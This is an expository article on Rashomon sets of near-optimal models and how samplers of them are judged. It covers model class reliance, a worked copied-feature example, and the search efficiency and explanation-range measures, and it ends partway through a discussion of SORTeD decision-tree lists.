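# Sampling explanations from a Rashomon set: generalisability and implementation sparsity

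## Near-optimal models and why their explanations differ

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that predict some data almost as well as a chosen reference model. Its members can work in quite different ways. One model that predicts loan repayment may rely on income, while another, about as accurate, relies on the length of credit history. An analyst who trains a single model and reports which features it relies on is describing one member of the set, and the features reported could have been different for another member.

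The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) recounts his observation that this happens very often. If the data are consistent with more than one explanation, an analyst can report a range, from the least to the most that any good model depends on a given feature. Finding that range usually requires a varied sample of good models.

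### Which models belong to the set

Membership depends on a model class F, a loss L (a number that grows as predictions get worse), a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, state the tolerance as an added amount:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

If the reference model has a loss of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, every model in the class with a loss of up to 0.21 gets in. The proportional form states the tolerance as a fraction of the reference loss:

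R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(f_ref) }

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* and give ε = 0.02 as the setting for models whose loss is within 2% of the reference. With the same reference loss of 0.20, the limit is 0.204.

An added tolerance of 0.004 would have given the same set, so the choice between the two forms is mostly a matter of convenience. The exception is a reference model with zero loss, for which the proportional tolerance is also zero. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024) uses the added form in that case and the proportional form otherwise.

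The mathematics does not determine the tolerance ε. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a value small enough that the extra loss has little or no practical significance, so choosing it requires knowing what the predictions are for. Because a larger ε admits more models, it can widen the range of explanations but never narrow it.

Researchers also differ on the reference model. Semenova and colleagues typically use the model with the lowest loss on the training data. Fisher and colleagues prefer a model that the analyst fixes in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries, because this simplifies the theory. The best model in a class is generally unknown, but a weaker reference from the same class raises the loss limit, so the resulting set still includes every model that would qualify if the best model were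 the reference. Li and colleagues start from any trained model the user has and treat it as a black box.

The model class may be narrow, such as decision trees up to a certain depth, or it may mix linear functions with polynomials and other forms. Any claim about "all good models" applies only to that class. For example, a feature might be necessary for good performance in a linear model but not in a decision tree.

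The population Rashomon set is defined by expected loss over the population from which the data came. The empirical Rashomon set uses average loss on the sample instead, and is the only one we can compute. A model that overfits the sample may belong to the empirical set but fall well outside the population set. Fisher and colleagues prove bounds that connect the ranges of importance in the two sets, under conditions on the loss and the model class.

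### Three models with the same predictions

An attribution is a number that says how much a feature, or a group of features, contributes to a model's predictions or accuracy. Permutation importance is a common one. The analyst takes a trained model, measures its loss, shuffles the values of one feature across the rows of the data, and measures the loss again without retraining. The shuffled column keeps its overall distribution but no longer has any connection with the outcome. The importance is the rise in loss:

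importance as a difference = loss after shuffling − original loss

Fisher and colleagues mainly use a ratio, which they call model reliance:

importance as a ratio = loss after shuffling ÷ original loss

A ratio of 1 means shuffling made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the loss. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model's predictions rise with a feature that actually lowers the outcome, but such models are typically suboptimal. Breiman used one random shuffle, but Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one row's feature value with another row's remaining values, so the result doesn't depend on a particular shuffle.

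A small example shows how these numbers can disagree across equally good models. Suppose that a dataset has a feature x1 with mean 0 and variance 1, and that x2 is an exact copy of it, as might happen when someone merges two tables that both hold the same measurement. The outcome y equals x1 plus independent noise with variance 0.5. Consider models of the form

f(x) = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2

with w between 0 and 1. Because x1 and x2 are always equal, every such model predicts exactly x1 on every row, whatever w is. The mean squared error is 0.5 for all of them. Even a tolerance of zero would keep them all in the Rashomon set.

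Shuffling x1 replaces its value with x1′ from another row and leaves x2 unchanged, so the model's error becomes w(x1 − x1′) plus the noise. The difference x1 − x1′ has variance 2, so the loss rises from 0.5 to 2w² + 0.5. The importance of x1 is therefore 2w² as a difference and 1 + 4w² as a ratio. The same calculation holds for x2 with 1 − w in place of w.

| Model | Loss | x1, difference | x1, ratio | x2, difference | x2, ratio |
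|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use x1 (w = 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Use x2 (w = 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Use half of each (w = ½) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The model that uses only x1 makes x1 look essential and x2 useless, and the model that uses only x2 does the opposite. In the third model, both features look fairly minor. Their importance scores add up to 1, half the score of the single feature used in each of the other models, because importance here grows with the square of the weight. Shuffling both columns together, so that each row receives a matching pair from another row, raises the loss by 2 in all three models, so the models differ only in how that importance is divided between x1 and x2.

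The disagreement comes entirely from rows that could never occur. In the real data x1 and x2 are always equal, and shuffling one of them creates rows where they differ. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that impossible combinations can influence permutation importance, and they define a conditional version that shuffles x1 only among rows with the same x2. With a copied feature, the conditional shuffle changes nothing, so the ratio is 1 for every model and both features. This correctly shows that x1 adds nothing once x2 is known, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the underlying measurement is worth collecting.

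Exact copies are an extreme case, but features often overlap, and Fisher and colleagues describe high correlation between features as a common scenario in which several models reach a low loss. This can also happen when the features are not near-duplicates. Li and colleagues give the example of a few circles and triangles on a plane, where a straight line based on the two coordinates separates the circles from the triangles, and so does a rule based only on shape.

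### From one importance to a range

Model class reliance, which Fisher and colleagues introduced, replaces the single importance with the lowest and highest values that any model in the Rashomon set gives to a feature:

model class reliance = [ lowest importance of the feature over R(ε), highest importance of the feature over R(ε) ]

For the copied feature, with w between 0 and 1, the range for x1 runs from 0 to 2 as a difference and from 1 to 5 as a ratio, so good models may use x1 heavily or ignore it. The range for x2 is identical. If the lower end were high, every good model in the class would rely on the feature, whereas a low upper end would let the analyst drop it with little increase in error, whichever model came out of training.

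The upper end of the range is somewhat suspect because it may result from the boundaries of the class. If w is 10, x2 gets a weight of −9. The predictions are still exactly x1 and the loss is still 0.5, but shuffling x1 now raises the loss by 200. If the class doesn't limit the weights, the range has no upper end.

Fisher and colleagues encountered a milder form of this in their main application. COMPAS scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, using a proprietary formula that outsiders cannot inspect. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they trained flexible regression models to predict the COMPAS score. They used 500 records to fit a reference model and to set ε at a tenth of its cross-validated loss (an estimate of loss on records held back from fitting), and computed the ranges on the other 2,873. The ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.56 for race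 and sex together, and from 1.77 to 3.61 for age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony.

These two ranges do not overlap, so on this sample every model within the tolerance relied more on age, priors and the charge than on race and sex. The reference model alone, with ratios of 1.09 and 2.78, could not have supported a claim about the others. The gap between the ranges is small, though, and when the authors resampled the data to allow for chance, the intervals widened to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96, which overlap. The figure of 3.61 was the highest ratio of any model in the class, accurate or not. It reflects the limits the authors placed on the models, and they warn that the true reliance of COMPAS on age, priors and the charge may be higher.

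Applying these results to COMPAS requires the further assumption that the class contains at least one good model that relies on the features to the same degree as the hidden formula does.

### Why a sample has to stand in for the set

Fisher and colleagues found their ranges by optimisation. Their method is tractable for linear models and for a family of kernel regressions under squared error, and they leave neural networks as an open problem. The alternative is to list every model in the class and keep those whose loss is within the tolerance.

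The numbers rule this out almost everywhere. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, put the number of decision trees of depth up to 4 on only 10 yes-or-no features at 9.338 × 10²⁰, and later papers, among them those of Xin and colleagues and Li and colleagues, repeat the figure as "more than" that number. It appears to be too high. The formula behind it allows up to 2ⁿ splits on the level beneath n splits, where a binary tree has room for 2n. A direct count goes as follows: a tree of depth at most d on p features is either a single leaf or a split on one of the p features, with two subtrees of depth at most d − 1 on the p − 1 features that remain. This gives

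T(d, p) = 1 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 1

which matches the paper's figure of 5.329 × 10⁶ for depth 3 and comes to about 5.6 × 10¹³ for depth 4. The correction does not rescue enumeration. At a thousand trees a second, checking them all would take nearly 1,800 years, and the case is a toy one. For models with continuous weights there is no list to go through, as the copied feature already shows: every value of w is a separate model.

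Sparse decision trees are a partial exception. The full class is enormous, but the good trees are a small part of it, and Xin and colleagues' TreeFARMS algorithm finds them all without visiting the rest. It grows trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree, along with every tree that could grow from it, as soon as the loss from its finished leaves exceeds the limit. The resulting set often fits in memory, but on the COMPAS data one setting with a tolerance of 15% gives 10¹² trees, and Xin and colleagues then draw a random sample from their compressed representation of the set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) still describes the memory and running time for such trees as immense, and offers an approximation that recovers almost all of the set.

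Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, argue that listing every model in a Rashomon set brings redundancy and that a representative sample is enough for many applications.

A sampler produces such a sample from the data, a reference model, a loss, a tolerance and an attribution method. It proposes candidate models, measures the loss of each and keeps the valid ones, meaning those whose loss is within the tolerance. It outputs the valid models with their attributions, and the reported range for each feature runs from its lowest to its highest attribution across these models.

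That range can be narrower than the true range on the same data but never wider, because the true range covers every valid model. The gap depends much more on which models the sampler finds than on how many. With the copied feature, a thousand models with w between 0.4 and 0.6 would put the importance of x1 between 0.32 and 0.72, while two models with w = 0 and w = 1 would give the full range from 0 to 2.

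In a 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues proposed two requirements for samplers, which they called axioms. The AISTATS conference version, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026), restates both and scores samplers with a search efficiency ratio and a functional explanation range. Generalisability means that a sampler must work with any reference model and any loss, and with attributions for groups of features as well as single ones. It does not refer to accuracy on new data. Implementation sparsity means that a sampler should spend little of its search on invalid models and return no two models with the same attributions, although the name suggests ease of programming.

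## Generalisability: any reference model, any loss, any order of attribution

Many samplers begin by training their own model of one type, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and the resulting range of explanations describes models of that type. This doesn't suit someone who already has a model, perhaps a network bought from a supplier, and wants to know whether equally good models would give different explanations. Li and colleagues proposed generalisability with this user in mind, and their 2024 preprint divides it into model structure, model evaluation and feature attribution.

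### What the requirement covers

Model structure generalisability means that a sampler works with any reference model, whatever its form or training method. A straight line, a curved boundary, a decision tree and a clustering algorithm that does not use the labels can all separate the circles from the triangles in the example. A sampler should be able to start from any of them.

Clustering fits this scheme less well than the other tasks do. Without labels there is no accuracy to measure, so Li and colleagues treat the reference model's output as the correct answer. The reference then has zero loss, and another model's loss is how far its output departs from the reference's. The Rashomon set for clustering therefore contains models that nearly reproduce the reference's output, though they may use different features to do so. It may exclude a model that seems to describe the data equally well.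 Suppose one algorithm groups customers by age and another groups them by spending, and the groups are equally tight. If the first is the reference, the second would have a large loss and would probably fall outside the set.

Model evaluation generalisability means using one metric to decide whether each sampled model belongs to the Rashomon set, whatever loss it was trained with. Li and colleagues think most samplers already meet this condition because they stay within one model class.

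Feature attribution generalisability has two conditions. The sampler must use the same attribution method throughout, because different methods can give different scores to the same feature of the same model, and a sample that mixed them would confuse disagreement between methods with disagreement between models. The method must also be able to score groups of features. For a pair, Li and colleagues define the interaction as

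interaction of x1 and x2 = importance of the pair − importance of x1 − importance of x2

where the importance of the pair is the rise in loss after shuffling both features.

In the copied-feature example, shuffling x1 and x2 together raised the loss by 2 in every model. For the model that uses only x1, the interaction is 2 − 2 − 0 = 0. For the model that uses half of each, it is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. Both features looked minor in that model because each copy partly compensates when the other is shuffled, and the interaction score captures the importance that the single scores miss. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the interaction is 4w(1 − w), so it also varies across models, from 0 to 1.

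"Any order" means that the method can score groups of features of any size, though users don't have to compute every score. The version of the COMPAS data that Li and colleagues use has 12 yes-or-no features, which form 66 pairs and 4,095 groups of all sizes, and their experiments go no further than pairs.

In the abstract of the 2026 conference paper, Li and colleagues define a generalisable sampler as one that accepts "arbitrary reference models and loss functions". This definition leaves out attribution. It also requires that the user can choose the metric, whereas the 2024 definition required only that all models be judged by the same one. A sampler with a single built-in loss can therefore meet the 2024 definition, if it applies that loss to every model, but not the 2026 definition.

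### How a weak reference loosens the tolerance

A sampler that accepts any reference model will sometimes receive a mediocre one. A weaker reference from the same class only raises the loss limit, so the set still contains every model it would contain with the best reference. Fisher and colleagues call the set conservative for this reason.

The price is that worse models get in too. Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.20, the reference has a loss of 0.22, and the tolerance is 5%. Built on the best model, the set would admit losses up to 0.21. Built on the reference, it admits losses up to 0.231, which is 15.5% above the best. The reference itself would not have qualified for the stricter set. In general, if the reference's loss exceeds the best by a fraction g, the true tolerance is

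ε + g + εg

The analyst chooses ε but usually doesn't know g, because the best model is unknown. A stated tolerance of 5% therefore means at least 5%.

This affects some conclusions more than others. If every model in the larger set relies heavily on income, so does every model in the smaller one. But if some model in the larger set ignores income, it may be there only because the reference was weak. Li and colleagues report in the 2026 abstract that attributions still matched the ground truth and accepted domain knowledge when the reference was sub-optimal. That is encouraging for the problems they tested, but the containment argument does not guarantee it elsewhere.

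The argument also assumes that the reference belongs to the class under study. A reference from outside the class can have a lower loss than any model in it, and the set may then shrink or be empty. This happened when Li and colleagues compared several samplers using the lowest loss of any trained model as the common reference. In one comparison, a neural network had the lowest loss, and some decision trees that had qualified against their own reference no longer did. A sampler for logistic regression, the variable importance cloud (VIC), found no valid models on a breast cancer dataset or a credit risk dataset at a tolerance of 1%.

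### How the metric changes membership

Log-loss, a common loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct class. Li and colleagues point to two predictions for a two-class case, [0.51, 0.49] and [0.49, 0.51]. If the first class is correct, the log-losses are nearly equal, at 0.673 and 0.713, but the decisions are opposite because each model picks the class with the higher probability.

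Now suppose that the reference gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 in every case, and that a rival gives it 0.49. The rival's log-loss is just under 6% higher, so a log-loss tolerance of 6% admits a model that is wrong every time, which accuracy would exclude. Log-loss can also be the stricter metric. A model that gives the correct class 0.99 makes the same decisions as one that gives it 0.51, but their log-losses are 0.010 and 0.673. If the first is the reference, accuracy admits the second and log-loss excludes it.

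Li and colleagues give a regression example in which they trained models to solve quadratic equations. Their random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an R² of 0.98 (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for) and a mean absolute error of 0.05. The forest qualifies if the threshold is an R² above 0.95, but not if it is a mean absolute error of at most 0.03. Part of this difference comes from how strict the thresholds are. The forest would also have failed an R² threshold of 0.99, and it would have met an error threshold of 0.06. The metric and the threshold therefore have to be chosen together, and Li and colleagues decline to recommend either a metric or a reference model.

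Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence that the metric matters by itself. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, they ran AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that train and tune many models automatically, on 28 classification datasets. For each metric, they took the best model from each package as its reference. By accuracy, AutoGluon's reference was better on 24 datasets and H2O's on 4. By recall, the share of actual positive cases that a model finds, AutoGluon's was better on 2 and H2O's on 25. If an analyst pooled the models from both packages, switching from accuracy to recall would usually change which package supplied the reference, and therefore the threshold for all the other models.

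### Several metrics, fresh data and separate data owners

One response is to require good performance on more than one metric. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, argue that most existing definitions are too narrow because they use loss alone, and often a single model class or a fixed, already processed dataset. In their definition, two models belong to the same Rashomon set if the difference between them is within a threshold on every chosen metric:

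δᵢ(h₁, h₂) ≤ εᵢ for every metric i

Here h₁ and h₂ are the models, δᵢ measures their difference on metric i, and εᵢ is the threshold for that metric.

This compares pairs of models without a reference, so the set can be ambiguous. For example, if three models have accuracies of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 and the threshold is 0.05, the middle model is within the threshold of both others, but those two are 0.08 apart. Unless a reference is fixed, it is unclear whether the models form one set or two.

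Woźnica and colleagues keep the references. They build one Rashomon set for each of two metrics and take the models that belong to both, which they call the Rashomon intersection. Here is an invented example, with a tolerance of 0.05 on each metric:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Within 0.05 of best accuracy | Within 0.05 of best recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| B | 0.84 | 0.80 | no | yes |
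| C | 0.87 | 0.76 | yes | yes |

Only C is in the intersection, though it is the best model on neither metric. Because the intersection can exclude both original references, Woźnica and colleagues choose a new joint reference, the model in the intersection with the highest weighted sum of the two metrics. The user can set the weights or derive them from the models' scores with one of two formulas.

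Multi-metric Rashomon sets are compatible with generalisability, because a sampler that accepts any loss should be able to handle them. For each model, an analyst can divide the shortfall on each metric by that metric's tolerance and use the largest result as the loss. Models with a loss of at most 1 are in the intersection of the single-metric sets.

Researchers must also choose which data to compute the loss on. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) uses a validation set, which the models did not train on, so that a model cannot qualify just by memorising its training data. Spieker and colleagues trained models to predict a car's actions from driving scenes and kept those with at least 95% of the best model's performance on the validation set. All 100 boosted-tree models qualified, because they were within 2% of one another, but only 32 of 116 graph neural networks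 did. The two kinds of model process a scene differently, and the paper selects from each separately. Measuring loss on a validation set does not establish whether a range of explanations holds up on new data.

The data may also belong to several parties. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) adapts the multi-metric definition to this setting in three ways. A model can qualify on the combined figures, at a required share of the participants, or at one particular participant. Suppose three hospitals of equal size use the same reference model and a threshold of 0.04 on the difference in accuracy. A model's accuracy differs from the reference's by 0.01 at two of the hospitals and by 0.07 at the third. The average difference is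 0.03, so the model qualifies on the combined figures. It also qualifies if it must meet the threshold at two-thirds of the hospitals, but it does not qualify at the third hospital.

### Generality against exactness

Li and colleagues call generalisability an axiom, but it works more like a design preference. Axioms usually have consequences. The Shapley value, for example, is the only way of dividing a joint payoff among players that satisfies a short list of axioms. Nothing comparable follows from generalisability, which concerns what a sampler accepts as input, not how much of the Rashomon set it finds. A sampler that always returns only the reference model accepts any reference, any loss and any attribution method, so it satisfies the requirement, yet the range it reports for every feature has zero width.

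Li and colleagues are fairly relaxed about generalisability. They conclude in the preprint that samplers should follow "(or at least consider)" their two principles. They allow model structure generalisability to vary between samplers, but consider a common metric and a common attribution method essential.

A sampler tied to one model class can exploit the structure of that class, which is a reason not to insist that a sampler work with every model structure. TreeFARMS finds every good sparse tree this way. For linear and kernel models, Fisher and colleagues compute a boundary that encloses the whole class, so the true range of importance on the data lies within the limits they report. A sampler that treats the reference model as a black box cannot use such structure, so the analyst cannot tell how far its range falls short of the true one.

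An exact Rashomon set may still contain the wrong models. A complete list of good trees doesn't show how alternatives to a hospital's neural network behave. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the exact Rashomon set of a network as generally intractable and approximates it by training the same architecture repeatedly, which finds only the models that those training procedures can reach. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) presents a method that searches several model classes and their settings together, and its results on how feature importance varies between classes call into question the common practice of interpreting data through a single class.

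Which consideration matters more depends on the claim the analyst wants to make. One example is enough to show that a model can be good without relying on a feature, and a general sampler can supply it if the reference model was strong enough for the example to count as good. Showing that every good model relies on the feature requires ruling out exceptions among the models the sampler never returned. So far that has required a method built for a particular model class, so the conclusion covers only that class.

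## Implementation sparsity: few models, different explanations

A sampler that accepts any reference model and any loss may still sample poorly. It could spend most of its time on models outside the Rashomon set, or return many good models that all give the same explanation. Li and colleagues proposed implementation sparsity to rule out both problems. Their 2024 preprint divides it into search efficiency, which concerns the models a sampler tries, and functional sparsity, which concerns the models it returns. The 2026 abstract by Li and colleagues combines the two in the phrase "small, attribution-diverse subset of valid models".

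### Search efficiency

In the example of circles and triangles, infinitely many straight lines separate the two shapes, and infinitely many others cut through one of the groups. A sampler that draws lines at random will test a lot of bad ones and throw them away. Li and colleagues measure this waste with the search efficiency ratio:

SER = number of valid models ÷ number of models searched

An SER of 0.8 means that one in five candidates fell outside the tolerance. Li and colleagues consider TreeFARMS efficient and random starting weights for neural networks less efficient. They claim an SER of 1 for their own sampler, GRS.

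Every candidate counts equally in the ratio, however long it takes to produce. A neural network trained from scratch counts as one model, and so does a slightly adjusted copy of an existing network, which takes a fraction of the time. The partial trees that TreeFARMS discards take time to build but don't count at all. Anyone choosing between samplers would therefore also want to know their running times.

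SER also rises when the analyst loosens the tolerance or uses a weaker reference model, even if the search is unchanged. A sampler that makes only tiny changes to the reference model will have an SER close to 1 because it will hardly ever leave the Rashomon set, but its sample will consist of near-copies.

### When two models give the same explanation

Li and colleagues call two models functionally redundant if their attributions are the same for all features, even if the models work differently inside. For example, if a decision tree and a neural network have the same attributions, a sampler should return only one of them, because the other adds nothing to the range of explanations.

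The comparison can include groups of features. Suppose two models both give x1 and x2 an importance of 0.2, but the features interact in only one model. The models look redundant if the analyst computes only single-feature scores, but scoring the pair as well reveals the difference.

To measure how far apart two explanations are, Li and colleagues use the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest single difference between the two lists of attributions:

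distance between f and g = max over I of | q_I(f) − q_I(g) |

Here I is a feature or group of features, and q_I(f) is its attribution in model f. Redundant models have a distance of 0. Mathematicians also write this distance as a limit:

distance between f and g = lim (p → ∞) ( Σ_I | q_I(f) − q_I(g) |^p )^(1/p)

The preprint's formula omits the power p inside the sum, which must be a slip. As printed, it would give a distance of 1 between any two models that differ, because the p-th root of any positive number approaches 1 as p grows.

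The functional explanation range describes the sample as a whole. It adds up the width of the range for every attribution:

FER = Σ_I ( highest q_I in the sample − lowest q_I in the sample )

Suppose that a sampler searches five models, of which four are valid, and that the data have two features:

| Model | Valid | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
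| B | yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | yes | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| D | yes | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| E | no | – | – |

The SER is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. A and B are redundant. A and C differ by 0.10 on x1 and by 0.08 on x2, so their distance is 0.10. A and D are only 0.01 apart. The importance of x1 ranges from 0.20 to 0.31 and that of x2 from 0.10 to 0.18, so the FER over single features is 0.11 + 0.08 = 0.19.

Keeping only C and D leaves the FER at 0.19, because these two models between them have the highest and lowest scores for both features. The SER should still count all four valid models. If it counted only the two that remain, it would fall to 0.4, and the search would look wasteful just because duplicates had been removed.

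This kind of pruning can always preserve the FER with at most two models per attribution, because each attribution has one highest and one lowest value in a sample. For the 12 features in the COMPAS data, that is at most 24 models, and for the features and their 66 pairs it is at most 156. A list of a million trees can therefore shrink to a few dozen, but it is difficult to find those few dozen without first producing the million.

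Neither SER nor FER measures how many models a sampler returns, although the 2026 abstract specifies a small subset. A sampler that returned a million valid models, each slightly different from the rest, would meet the 2024 definition.

### How many good models are duplicates

Redundancy can be common among decision trees. Suppose a tree predicts "yes" only if x1 and x2 are both true. Its predictions are the same for every input whether it checks x1 or x2 first, but TreeFARMS lists the two versions as separate trees. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) converted each tree into a minimal logical formula that is the same for all trees with identical predictions. For several datasets, they counted the distinct formulas in the Rashomon set and the trees that remain after removing those with trivial splits, where both branches end in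 the same prediction.

| Dataset | All trees | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

There were only about 8 to 20 distinct functions for every 100 trees. Loosening the tolerance doesn't necessarily produce more distinct functions. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), it increased the number of trees, but the number of distinct prediction patterns stayed fairly stable.

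Whether equivalent trees in a sample are redundant depends on the attribution method. Permutation importance uses only a model's predictions, so trees with the same predictions for every input get the same scores and are redundant. Gini importance measures how well a feature's splits separate the classes, which also depends on the order of the splits. It would give different scores to the tree that splits on x1 first and the one that splits on x2 first, so neither would be redundant.

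A looser check compares predictions only on the rows in the data. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) did this in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*. On a dataset of home-equity loans, 5,497 good trees gave 347 distinct sets of predictions, and on a synthetic dataset, 6,573 trees gave 1,373. To have the trees vote on each prediction, they grouped similar trees into 50 clusters for the loans and 10 for the synthetic data, and gave each cluster one vote.

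A sampler of explanations shouldn't remove models just because their predictions match on the real rows, although doing so makes sense for voting. In the copied-feature example, every model makes the same predictions on those rows, yet the importance of x1 ranges from 0 to 2. Keeping only one model would hide the disagreement that the analyst is looking for. The check by McTavish and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every input, including rows that shuffling creates but that can't occur in real data.

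### Why a distance above zero is a weak test

Functional sparsity requires only that the distance between any two models in the sample be above zero. Models A and D meet this requirement with a distance of 0.01, although few analysts would describe them differently. A sampler could return thousands of such models and still satisfy it.

Random shuffling makes the test weaker still. If the analyst draws a new shuffle for each model, even two identical models will usually get different scores. In their quadratic-equation experiment, for example, Li and colleagues measured the importance of the coefficient a in the exact formula 100 times. The average was 17.61 with a standard error of 0.15, which implies that a single measurement typically varies by about 1.5. The problem goes away if the analyst uses the same shuffles for every model, or averages over all pairs of rows as Fisher and colleagues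 do.

A minimum distance would be a better rule. The sampler would go through the valid models and keep each one only if it is at least δ away from every model already kept. With δ = 0.05 in the example, the sampler keeps A, drops B, keeps C and drops D. The FER then falls from 0.19 to 0.18, because D had the highest score for x1. If the sampler starts with D instead, it keeps D and C, and the FER stays at 0.19.

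Every dropped model is within δ of a kept one on every attribution, so dropping models moves each end of an attribution's range inward by less than δ. The FER falls by less than 2δ for each attribution. Like the tolerance, δ is a judgement about what matters in practice. A sensible choice is the smallest difference that would change what the analyst reports, provided this is larger than the variation from shuffling.

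### What FER leaves out

FER depends on the units of the attributions. With squared-error loss, converting the outcome from metres to centimetres multiplies the importance scores and the FER by 10,000. Dividing every score by the reference model's loss removes the units, but an FER based on log-loss still isn't comparable with one based on accuracy. FER is also a total, so it doesn't show which features' scores vary. An FER of 0.19 could mean that the scores of two features vary moderately, or that one varies a lot and the other not at all.

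Adding features tends to increase FER even if they contain no new information. In the copied-feature example, x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 2, so the FER over single features is 4. Adding a third copy of the measurement, with weights that are still non-negative and add up to 1, raises it to 6. Comparing FER across datasets is therefore risky, but comparing samplers on the same data is safer if they use the same attributions, reference loss and tolerance.

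Because FER uses only the highest and lowest scores, a single unusual model can determine it. Suppose income has an importance of 0.30 in 999 models and 0.10 in one. The range is the same as for 1,000 models spread evenly between those values. FER is appropriate for checking whether a good model can work without income, but less helpful for finding out whether such models are rare.

Counting models won't reliably answer that second question either, because of the duplicates. The Rashomon Importance Distribution pools importance scores from all the good models found on many resampled versions of a dataset. McTavish and colleagues found that equivalent trees distort it, because it counts a function once for every tree that expresses it. They correct this by counting each function only once. Even then, a count depends on how the chosen model class divides up the possibilities, and is not the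 probability that an explanation is true.

The ranges also don't show which importances occur together. With the copied feature, both ranges run from 0 to 2, but no model with weights between 0 and 1 relies heavily on both features or on neither, because less weight on one copy means more on the other. In the five-model example, the highest scores are 0.31 for x1 and 0.18 for x2, and no single model has both. Reporting all the attributions for each sampled model would make this clear, and a small sample keeps the list readable.

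### Measuring coverage

A coverage measure would show whether a sample misses explanations between the extremes. One option is to find, for each valid model, the nearest model in the sample, and then take the largest of these distances:

coverage gap = max over valid f of ( min over g in the sample of distance between f and g )

A small coverage gap means that every valid explanation has a close match in the sample. The copied-feature example shows how the gap differs from FER. A sample with only the models w = 0 and w = 1 has importance scores of (0, 2) and (2, 0). Its FER is 4, the maximum, but it omits the model that uses half of each feature and scores (0.5, 0.5). That model is 1.5 away from both sampled models, so the coverage gap is 1.5. Adding it reduces the gap to 0.75 and leaves the FER at 4.

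In this case, scoring the pair would also reveal the missing explanation. Only the middle model has an interaction, with a score of 1, so adding that model raises the FER from 4 to 5 if the sum includes pairs. However, scoring pairs won't always reveal a missing explanation.

Computing the coverage gap exactly requires the whole Rashomon set. If the full set is unavailable, the analyst could compare the sample with a large pool of valid models from a different sampler, but the comparison would not account for explanations that both samplers missed.

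### Ranking features with fewer trees

Some evidence from decision trees suggests that a modest number of models can approximate a very large set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports ambiguity, the share of people who receive conflicting predictions from different good models. TreeFARMS found a set of more than 2 million trees with an ambiguity of about 0.52, and a simpler procedure produced much smaller sets with ambiguity close to that. Like FER, ambiguity can never fall when models are added, but it measures disagreement over predictions, not explanations.

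Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) tested explanations more directly in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their algorithm, SORTeD, lists good trees from best to worst, so a user can ask for the best 100. TreeFARMS does not sort them and needs a tolerance set in advance, which is hard to choose well. With trees of depth up to 4, a tolerance of 16% gives about ten trees on the *hypothyroid* dataset and more than a million on *spect*.

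SORTeD scores each tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for every leaf. It first finds the best tree and stores the best subtrees it finds during that search. Then, for each feature that could form the first split, it combines subtrees for the left branch with subtrees for the right, in order of score. Suppose the two best left subtrees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best right subtrees score 0.10 and 0.32. Ignoring the penalty for the split, the best combination scores 0.20. The next one must replace either the right subtree, for a score of 0.42, or the left, for 0.50. SORTeD picks the combination that scores 0.42 and saves the other for later. It applies the same procedure inside each subtree and builds new subtrees only when it needs them.

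The user can stop SORTeD at any point and keep the best trees found so far, which form a Rashomon set with a smaller tolerance. When it produced the whole set for a given tolerance, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

Arslan and colleagues then tested whether a short list of the best trees gives the same feature ranking as a long one. They drew 20 bootstrap samples (random samples of rows, with repeats allowed) from each of 29 datasets and built trees up to depth 4. To score a feature, they removed it, rebuilt the list and measured how much the list's scores worsened overall. They did this with the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000, and treated the ranking from 10,000 as the standard.

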